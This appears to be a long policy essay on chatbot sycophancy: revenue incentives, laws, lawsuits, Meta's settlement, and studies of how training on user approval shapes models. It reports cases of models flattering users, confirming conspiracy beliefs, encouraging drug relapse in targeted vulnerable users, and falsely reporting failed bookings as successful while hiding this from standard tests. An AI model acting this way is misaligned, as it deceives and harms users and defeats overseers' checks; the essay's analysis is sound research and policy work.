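Trade groups that opposed parts of SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, also wanted to leave more of these decisions to companies. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to the definition of sycophancy and to the rule against discouraging a child from taking breaks, which it said did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith interactions. The rule might, for example, cover a chatbot tutor that suggested finishing one last problem before stopping. The American Innovators Network warned that the vague rule on sycophancy would invite censorship, presumably because companies worried about violating it would suppress harmless encouragement too.

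TechNet objected to fixed limits on children's sessions and to set hours without notifications. The bill already required each company to assess the risks of its own product, and TechNet thought this assessment should determine the safeguards. TechNet also complained that SB 243 was too new for legislators to know whether it was working. The legislature replaced the definition of sycophancy but kept the time limits and the clause on breaks.

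These groups objected to the breadth of the data limit. In the committee's summary, none of them argued that chatbots need to learn from children's ratings or from how long children talk to them.

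## The case for changing what companies are paid and liable for

Some critics think that rules on training or conduct leave the underlying financial incentive in place. A company that earns more when people come back will look for ways to bring them back, and a law that bans one way makes the others more valuable. For instance, a company barred from training on return visits could still release the most captivating of several finished models. These critics think the law should change what the company gains from such choices, by limiting how it may earn money or by making it pay for the harm it causes.

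The main attraction of this approach is that legislators don't have to anticipate each new technique. The company knows its product better than any regulator. If a dependent user cost it more than she brought in, it would have a reason to check her return visits for signs of dependence and change the product.

### What each source of income rewards

The provider pays for the computing behind every reply, so long conversations are not automatically profitable. If the provider sells advertising, each message is another chance to show an ad. As long as the ads earn more than the replies cost, the company gains from a longer session, even if the session is long because the user has repeatedly failed to get a spreadsheet formula to work.

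Payment per use also rewards longer conversations, but the customer sees the bill and has a reason to stop. An employer paying for its staff to use a chatbot wants them to finish their tasks and gains nothing if the chatbot makes them linger. In-app purchases reward attachment more directly. If a companion app sells virtual gifts for its characters, the users who spend the most are probably those who have grown fond of a character.

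A flat subscription makes heavy use a cost, because the fee stays the same however many replies the company has to generate. But the company also cares how long the subscriber keeps paying. If she has a probability q of canceling each month, she stays for 1/q months on average, and the total profit from her is

(monthly fee − cost per message × messages per month) / q.

The numbers below are invented, with a fee of $20 a month and a cost of one cent per message.

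| Subscriber | Messages per month | Monthly profit | Chance of canceling each month | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 300 | $17 | 10% | $170 |
| Attached | 1,000 | $10 | 4% | $250 |
| Constant | 2,500 | −$5 | 2% | −$250 |

The attached subscriber is worth the most to the company, although she costs more than three times as much to serve as the occasional one. The company loses money on the constant subscriber and would benefit from capping her messages. Its ideal customer would never consider canceling but would write only twice a week. Subscriptions therefore discourage very long use but still reward dependence, which is a serious problem with treating them as the safe alternative to advertising.

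### OpenAI's growth target and advertising rules

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold users' attention. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company was under its greatest competitive pressure yet and that its safer new model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation for the Times. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by year's end.

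The target doesn't flatly contradict the August statement, because the daily active users figure counts people, not minutes, and a company can raise it by winning new customers or being useful on more days. But the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April had stood out in tests partly because users were more likely to return to it daily, which would have given a team trying to meet the October target a reason to launch it.

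OpenAI added a second source of income in 2026. In January it announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would not optimize for the time users spend in ChatGPT. It also planned to keep ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health.

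Keeping ads separate from answers should stop ChatGPT from praising sponsors' products. It does little about flattery, which would raise ad revenue by getting users to send more messages and so see more ads. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent does address that incentive, but it is a company policy that OpenAI could revise if growth slowed.

Supporters of the federal Youth AI Privacy Act argue that its limits on advertising to minors would weaken the incentive to build addictive chatbots. They are probably right about services funded by ads, because a teenager's extra hour would cost the company money and earn it nothing. The limits would change very little on subscription services, and they might lead some companies to replace ads with subscriptions, which reward attachment in a different way and exclude people who can't pay.

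### What regulators have asked companies

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, began asking about these incentives in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' harm to children. The first item on its published list of questions was how they "monetize user engagement". The agency issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so a troubling answer would not in itself lead to a penalty. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that such studies often take years to produce a public report.

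State attorneys general (2025) made more specific demands in a December 9 letter to 13 companies. They attributed sycophancy partly to giving human feedback too much influence in training, for example through rewards based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also called manipulating users to increase retention a dark pattern. But none of their 16 requests was to stop training on ratings or return visits.

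In two of their requests, the attorneys general asked developers to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to tie the performance measures of staff and leaders to safety outcomes "instead of just user growth or revenue". They did not explain what separation would involve. For OpenAI's April update, it might have meant giving the final decision to someone who had no growth target and did not see the figures on return visits.

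The request about performance measures is easier to apply. An executive whose bonus depends on daily users has an incentive to believe a favorable A/B test. If part of her bonus depended on the model's sycophancy score, she would at least want the model to be tested for sycophancy.

Both requests closely follow the wording of proposals that Georgetown Law (2025) published a month earlier. Georgetown also called for an end to making money from minors' data, "including for AI training". The attorneys general left that out, although it was the proposal closest to a training restriction.

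Joint letters like this have no legal force, but they document that companies were warned, which can make a later lawsuit more persuasive, as Gizmodo pointed out. The attorneys general wrote that sycophantic outputs might already violate state laws on defective products and on unfair or deceptive practices. They gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to the changes. At least four signing states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia) later sued OpenAI.

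### Lawsuits over how chatbots are designed

Those four were among eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states filed separately but coordinated their suits, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed the platform to maximize engagement and that its safeguards were too weak for developing minds (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

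Plaintiffs in product-liability suits typically argue that a defective design or the lack of a necessary warning caused an injury. They can often support a design claim by pointing to a safer design that the company could have used. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, make this kind of argument. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication, and that she died soon after completing it. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on OpenAI's public Model Spec, in which refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule that users can't override, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed. They can make this argument without knowing which signals OpenAI used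 in training.

OpenAI contests these claims. The parents of Adam Raine, the California teenager after whom the state named its 2026 law, sued the company. OpenAI argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In the Wan case, a company spokesperson said OpenAI had discontinued the model, which it removed from the consumer app the day after her death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a late-2026 report on the cases in San Francisco, treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

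An obvious objection is that liability comes after the harm. No award will help Habib or Wan. Supporters of liability answer that the prospect of the next lawsuit changes what companies do now, but that depends on how much a company expects to pay. Roughly, its expected cost is

people seriously injured × chance that each sues and wins × average award.

Suppose a more flattering model would earn a company an extra $50 million and contribute to 20 serious injuries, with an average award of $10 million. If each injured person has a 10% chance of suing and winning, the company's expected damages are $20 million, so it still gains $30 million. If the chance is 50%, expected damages are $100 million and it loses $50 million. Plaintiffs may struggle to win that often, because many of the people worst affected were already ill or isolated, and the company will blame those causes.

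Lawsuits over milder harm have almost no chance of succeeding. Someone whose café fails is unlikely to sue over a chatbot's encouragement to open it, and someone who cut off her brother on a chatbot's advice may still think she was right to. Liability therefore pushes companies mainly to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide or delusion, and gives them little reason to reduce everyday flattery.

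Liability also cannot make a company fix a fault it hasn't noticed. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, without a court order, once the problem was clear. The threat of lawsuits might have given it a stronger reason to test for sycophancy before launch, but liability probably could not have achieved more than that in this case.

### What Meta's settlement changes

Lawsuits over addictive design can lead to court-ordered product changes, as a case against Meta shows. On August 26, 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta agreed to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and had concealed the risks. Meta denied the allegations, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The judge entered a consent judgment the same day that gave Meta six months to change its products, PPC Land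 (2026) reported.

The changes apply to users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and offer a feed without algorithmic personalization. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and may take concerns to the attorneys general.

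None of these terms limits what Meta may optimize its recommendation systems for. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) mainly objects to this, because Meta may keep using behavioral data to learn how to hold people's attention. Even with like counts hidden from teenagers, Meta can still record this approval signal.

The non-personalized feed comes closest to changing the objective, because it removes the optimized ranking altogether. But a teenager has to choose it, unless a parent makes it the default. That could limit its use, since only 1.8% of teenagers used another optional tool, Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, according to an internal document described in National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

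The two-hour limit, like the same default in California's chatbot law, reduces what Meta can gain from longer sessions, but it still has a reason to get teenagers to use their full allowance every day.

Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. According to EPIC, about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments. EPIC considers the total small relative to Meta's revenue. If Meta's main rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit for teenagers will fall to one hour. These conditions reflect a difficulty with suing companies one at a time rather than passing a statute that binds them all, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open another app.

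Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, stresses that settlements are compromises, so a court might order more than these terms require. A New Mexico judge had already imposed $942 million in penalties on Meta and limited minors to 90 hours of use a month, according to Stocktonia. That limit also restricts time rather than the goals of the ranking system.

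The settlement also came slowly. The states sued Meta in 2023, and by the time it settled, anyone who was 15 when they sued had turned 18 or was about to.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty could cover the objectives that Meta's settlement does not. Lawyers and trustees, who already owe such a duty, may charge for their work but may not use their position against the person who relies on them. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, proposes that companies entrusted with people's data should likewise have to act in those people's best interests.

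A chatbot company under this duty could still sell ads or subscriptions, but it would struggle to defend training a model on return visits without checking whether those visits did users any good. The duty would also apply if the company didn't train on return visits but chose to release the most habit-forming of its finished models. It would cover adults as well, unless legislators limited it to children.

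Some states have adopted related duties to protect children. In their letter, the attorneys general cited a Maryland law against encouraging children to take actions that are not in their best interests, and a Vermont law that imposes a duty of care. A duty of care mainly addresses carelessness, such as launching a model without testing it for sycophancy. A duty of loyalty addresses conflicts of interest, such as when a company knows its model is making people dependent but keeps it because those people renew their subscriptions.

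A user's best interests are hard to determine. A woman who wants to open a café may need to hear that her figures don't add up, but someone recovering from a breakdown may be better served by encouragement and may not have told the chatbot about the breakdown. Judges can handle clear conflicts between a company's interests and its users' interests, especially when the company's own research shows that a profitable feature is hurting people. They would have much more trouble with a slightly too agreeable model whose developer believes it makes users happier.

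## Whether training on user signals makes chatbots flatter and manipulate

The case for banning training on user signals depends on whether these signals make chatbots more flattering or manipulative. Conduct rules and liability don't depend on this, since they apply whatever caused the behavior. But if the signals don't have this effect, a ban would deprive developers of much useful feedback and protect little besides privacy. OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so that update can't settle the question. Other researchers have worked out when a reward can be expected to increase flattery, measured how people rate flattering answers, and compared models trained with and without users' reactions.

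### How a reward changes a model's habits

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects a trait such as flattery. They assume an idealized form of training in which the developer gives each answer a reward r and penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A smaller β therefore means stronger training.

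Now let s measure some trait of an answer, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. At first, training changes the average of s by about

Cov(r, s) / β.

The covariance, Cov(r, s), is positive if flattering answers tend to earn more reward than the model's other answers to the same prompt, and negative if they tend to earn less. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, it equals

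p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where p is the share of answers that had the trait before training.

Suppose a model flatters 30% of the people who bring it weak business plans, its flattering and candid answers get the scores from the café example, and β is 0.5. If approval has no weight in the reward, flattering answers get 0.17 less reward than candid ones. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.17), or about −0.036. Dividing by β shows that the rate of flattery falls by about 7 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for the other two weights, and its last column gives the exact result for this idealized training.

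| Weight on approval | Reward for flattery minus reward for candor | Change predicted by the formula | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | −7.1 points | 23% |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −4.2 points | 26% |
| 0.3 | +0.04 | +1.7 points | 32% |

With a weight of 0.1 on the approval term, the model flatters fewer people than before training, but more than it would have without the term. A company that compared the new model with the old one would see an improvement. It would find that the approval term increased flattery only if it compared the new model with a version trained without approval, which is the comparison that matters for a ban.

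The formula describes only the beginning of training. As training gets stronger, the highest-scoring answers count for more. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can then make flattery more common, even if candid answers score better on average. The starting model also matters, because if it almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, p is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

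Whether training on user signals produces flattery therefore depends on whether users prefer flattering answers to the model's other possible answers to the same question.

### When a reward favors agreement

Even if most raters prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model trained on their comparisons may still favor correction, because a few errors that nearly everyone rejects can offset many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 60% of raters choose the answer that agrees with the user, and that in the tenth, 99% choose the correction. The standard method converts these percentages to log-odds of about 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so correction gets a slightly higher reward on average.

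Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

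The researchers next drew several answers to each prompt from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, drawing more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and rarer where it favored correction. The reward favored correction on most of the prompts, so optimizing for it made those answers more truthful.

The experiment used questions with known answers and publicly available reward models, so the 30 to 40% figure is not an estimate for thumbs ratings or for advice about opening a café. But Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic if the people rating answers wrote the prompts themselves, as is the case with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings. Their reasoning is that people tend to prefer answers that repeat misconceptions they share, and the person who wrote a prompt is more likely than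 an independent rater to share any misconception in it. If the conjecture is right, it would justify treating user signals more strictly than paid annotation, but the paper does not test it.

### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the *Science* study on sycophantic advice that California's committee staff cited. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal behavior. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

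In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) described two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people read about a hypothetical dispute and then saw an AI answer that either supported the person in the wrong or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot to be sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

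People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the dispute less often. Yet in both experiments participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

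Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the sycophancy itself must have raised the ratings. This is good evidence that approval rises with flattery, at least for advice about personal conflicts. The preference for sycophantic answers doesn't seem to be only a preference for a warm tone. According to The Decoder's report on the *Science* study, neither giving the answers a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that an AI had written them reduced the effect.

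The evidence on engagement is less direct. According to the *Science* paper, "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But participants in the preprint's experiments reported only whether they intended to return to the model. They had also chosen conflicts that resembled cases where other people thought the user was wrong, so the results can't show that users prefer flattery when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, where a pleasant wrong answer soon fails.

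People nonetheless often ask chatbots for personal advice. Almost a third of American teenagers report using AI for "serious conversations", according to Stanford News (2026). Models trained on users' ratings will therefore learn from many ratings given by people in the same position as Cheng and colleagues' participants.

### How users rated harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, provides evidence from actual thumbs ratings. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They call this disempowerment potential. In the most serious cases, Claude confirmed the user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy, or wrote romantic messages that the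 user sent word for word.

The researchers used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. This pattern was consistent across all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across subjects.

When the transcripts suggested that harm had actually occurred, ratings varied with the type of harm. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted against their own values or judgment gave ratings well below average, and many expressed regret. One summary describes people who sent messages drafted by Claude and later wrote that "it wasn't me". Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognize, but someone who has come to believe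 in a conspiracy will probably give the chatbot a good rating for confirming it.

Training compares different answers to the same prompt, but Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Their results therefore don't establish the covariance that matters for training. A user who asked for support in a quarrel with her sister and received it might also have given a thumbs-up to a tactful, candid answer. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how users would have rated alternative answers.

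The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected answers using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing the best from a larger number of answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Raw ratings had suggested a strong preference for disempowering answers. The reward model showed no such strong preference, but it didn't penalize those answers either.

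This result could support either side, depending on what the reward model learned from. If it learned mostly from sources other than users' ratings, the result suggests that leaving the ratings out avoids some of the bias. If it learned from users' ratings too, the result suggests that a developer can correct for the bias in them. However, the prompts were artificial, and the grading model sometimes classified nearly identical answers differently, which could have hidden a small effect.

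The study also found that disempowerment potential in rated conversations rose during the year, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues point out that users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As Claude improved, users may also have had fewer failures on simple tasks to rate, leaving emotional conversations as a larger share of those rated. The rise therefore isn't proof that training on ratings was making Claude worse.

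### Training on simulated users

None of these studies trained a new model on approval to see what it would learn. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave Llama's answers positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained Llama on this feedback, collected feedback on the new version, and repeated the process.

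They set up four kinds of conversation. In one, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approved of answers that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage these users. In another, the user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Because the user could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Users' reactions showed much the same weakness in Kongsilp's later experiment, where simulated customers thanked a model for tasks it had failed.

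In the other two settings, the model learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the risks when a user was undecided about a harmful choice. Harmful behavior also increased in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran versions of the first setting in which only some users, as few as 2%, did. These users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds did not describe these users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the others.

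Shapira and colleagues' theory helps explain this result. The covariance depends on the prompt, which can include what the user has said about herself. Encouragement can therefore earn more reward than caution with one user and less with another, so the same training will push the model to encourage the first and caution the second.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The second, having another language model remove conversations with harmful answers before training, often helped. But in the booking setting, after this filtering, the model mostly stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged the user from traveling, for example by mentioning bad weather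 at the destination.

Standard tests also missed much of the harm. Training often had no effect on the models' scores for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gullible, the scores were indistinguishable from those of the original model. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who searched the reasoning for an intention to exploit people would rarely have found one.

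The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so these experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. The researchers argue that even a very small number of such users would be enough to have this effect, which is plausible. However, real feedback is much sparser and noisier than a simulator's. A model may need many thumbs-up from recognizably similar people to learn to treat them differently, and real users who want encouragement to take drugs may not be similar in any way a model can detect.

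None of the later work described here tests the study's main prediction, that models would learn to target a small minority. Meta trained models on real reactions but reported the effects by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the users were. Sharma and colleagues had real ratings and measured vulnerability, but did not train a model on the ratings. An experiment that combined training on real signals with measures of vulnerability would have to expose vulnerable people to a model that might harm them. Williams and colleagues cite such ethical problems, and the cost, as reasons for using simulations.

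### Training on real users' hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions avoids the main weakness of the simulations because it used real feedback. It compared three models that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from users. It is therefore the clearest evidence here of how an approval signal changes a model.

Its results also roughly fit the covariance formula. In the data that Meta used to predict hearts, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. Even at the lower weight, training on hearts nearly tripled the share of answers containing the word. By contrast, Han and colleagues had made sure that the predicted chance of a heart had little correlation with the length of an answer, and average length changed by no more than 2%.

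These traits were fairly innocent. When a user said she was having a bad day, the original model asked what was on her mind. One of the heart-trained versions instead offered encouragement and a list of resources. This might be a worse answer, but it isn't manipulation. The researchers measured helpfulness, safety and tone, but they do not report whether the models became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Their results show that an approval signal can change a chatbot's personality, but not that it produces the sycophancy Cheng and colleagues studied.

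It is more worrying that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Training on hearts therefore raised approval most in the kind of conversation where approval is a poor guide to whether the user is well served.

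Meta's results also suggest that a low weight doesn't reduce every side effect proportionally. The table compares the two heart-trained versions with the version that had no heart reward.

| Change from the version with no heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | +9.7% | +28% |
| Measured helpfulness | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | +1.3 points | +2.1 points |
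| Follow-up questions | About half as many | About half as many |

At a third of the higher weight, the model gained about a third as many extra hearts and lost only a quarter as much helpfulness. But its use of goodbyes rose more than 60% as much as at the higher weight, and it dropped about half of its follow-up questions. Its safety scores fell about as much as at the higher weight. A company that measured only helpfulness would have concluded that the lower weight did fairly little harm.

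These comparisons are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain in hearts runs from under 1% to almost 19%, so the lower weight's true effect on approval could have been negligible or two-thirds as large as the effect measured at the higher weight. Two weights are also too few to show whether the side effects disappear below some level. The experiment does show that a weight of 0.1 can change behavior the developer wasn't trying to change.

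### Why engagement signals may have different effects

Training a chatbot on approval can teach it different habits from training it on engagement. Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more likely to end conversations, whereas a reward for session length would encourage it to prolong them. Han and colleagues suspected that this habit might please users in the short term but reduce their longer-term engagement.

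Engagement signals can also conflict with one another. In the study of companion apps, manipulative replies to goodbyes kept people talking but made them more inclined to stop using the app. Rewarding session length would probably teach a model to use such replies, while rewarding continued use a month later might discourage them.

Retention would not be a safe signal either. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' preprint were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. If they did return more often, rewarding return visits would favor agreement in personal disputes even while discouraging guilt-tripping. The likely effect depends on both the signal and the trait, so a law that treats all engagement signals alike will be too strict about some combinations or too lenient about others.

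Retention is also difficult to train on. A user who returns next week may be responding to any of fifty answers, or to a deadline at work. The covariance in the formula between any one answer and a return visit is therefore likely to be small and hard to distinguish from chance. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than hearts. Developers may find it easier to use a more immediate measure, as Chai's researchers did when they predicted whether the user would continue the conversation.

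The evidence for restricting training on engagement is therefore mostly indirect. Flattery and manipulation can increase some kinds of use, or at least people's willingness to return, so a strong enough reward for that use would encourage both. For approval, there is also direct evidence from a live experiment in which training on the signal changed the model. California's bills don't match this evidence well, because their abandoned clauses were about engagement.

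### Whether the harm falls on a few people

Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that the worst effects of training on approval could fall on a small, vulnerable group. But in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the effect of sycophancy varied little with personality, demographics or attitudes toward AI, and the researchers concluded that anyone could be susceptible.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different harms. Many people will accept an answer that excuses their behavior in a quarrel, but far fewer will reward a chatbot for telling them that the police are secretly following them. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not users had rated them. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of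 reality. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of the first kind and 76,000 of the second. The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them.

If training affects this group differently, average results can be misleading. Suppose a model originally flatters 30% of users who would be better served by candor. After training, it flatters 90% of a gullible 2% of these users and 26% of the rest. The overall rate falls to about 27%, so the company could conclude that the model has improved. To detect the problem, the company would have to test the model with users who resemble the vulnerable group, which requires some idea of who they are.

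This possibility also strengthens the case for limits on minors' data, which would keep a company from directly rewarding model behavior that works only on teenagers. These limits might not fully protect minors, because Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one setting often carried over to others. A model that had learned to exploit lonely adults might also exploit a lonely 15-year-old.

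## How the pressure returns inside training

If a developer stops training on its own users' ratings and usage data, its next model could still learn to please people. The developer may keep using models shaped by earlier users' reactions, or obtain reactions from people who use other products. Legislators could widen a ban to cover those sources, but a rule on user signals would not stop paid raters and AI judges from favoring agreeable answers, because they can do so without any data from users.

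### Reward models and checkpoints from before a ban

A reward model keeps much of what its developer learned from users, even if the developer deletes the original data. With a predictor like Meta's, a developer could delete every heart on the day a ban took effect and still train its chatbot to earn hearts. The predictor would become less accurate as people's requests changed, but perhaps not for years. A law against using personal data for training might not apply, because the developer would no longer be using the data.

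Saved copies of the chatbot itself, known as checkpoints, pose a similar problem. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer has good reason to build its next version on an existing one. Later training may not remove the habits the older version learned.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined this in OLMo 3, a small open model whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged it with remarks such as "Are you sure?" After training on supervised examples, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. After the next stage, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it did so 32% of the time. The rate stayed about the same after the last stage, in which the developers rewarded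 answers for passing an automatic check rather than for pleasing anyone.

Replacing reward models trained on user signals with new ones built from other judgments would cost much less than going back to a checkpoint that predates all user signals. That earlier checkpoint might also be sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that Anthropic's Claude 2 already showed sycophancy when its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that its pretraining text and supervised examples had probably contributed. A developer could instead keep the current checkpoint and penalize sycophancy directly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

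### Learning from another model's answers

Developers often use distillation, which trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. If the teacher learned from user ratings to please users, the student may learn to do the same, even if its own developer never uses ratings.

The sharp rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy shows how hard this can be to notice. For nearly half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two answers, because OLMo's makers assumed that the larger model's would be better. But the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained a student model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell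 to 0.6%.

The training method, direct preference optimization, makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. The student therefore learns whatever distinguishes the two teachers, including habits that nobody meant to teach. Blank and colleagues predicted that the student's sycophancy would depend on

ln(preferred teacher's sycophancy rate / rejected teacher's sycophancy rate).

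If both teachers give in equally often, the formula gives zero, and training on the pairs should make the student neither more nor less sycophantic. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, the formula accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in sycophancy.

A reviewer reading the pairs would have seen little cause for concern. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of them, and were usually right to ask for a change. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time, so the data appeared to discourage agreement with errors. The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked most closely to sycophancy, but sycophancy did not fall, evidently because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

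The researchers did not investigate where the larger Qwen model got its habit, so their results don't show that a habit learned from user ratings would spread the same way. They trained only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them only on multiple-choice questions. Other traits don't always transfer as easily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a hidden habit of refusing requests barely passed to students trained on the teacher's text, but often passed to students trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. A developer has those probabilities for its own older models, which may make them riskier teachers than a rival's model that provides only text.

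Using a mix of teacher models helps limit sycophancy. For another large share of OLMo's pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. A developer could also measure how often each teacher gives in to users, and choose teachers with similar rates before generating any pairs.

### Votes on public leaderboards

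A developer that can't use its own users' ratings may be able to use other people's. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, anyone can submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine the ranking, which matters to investors and the press. These votes are approval signals like ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, but they come from visitors to another website.

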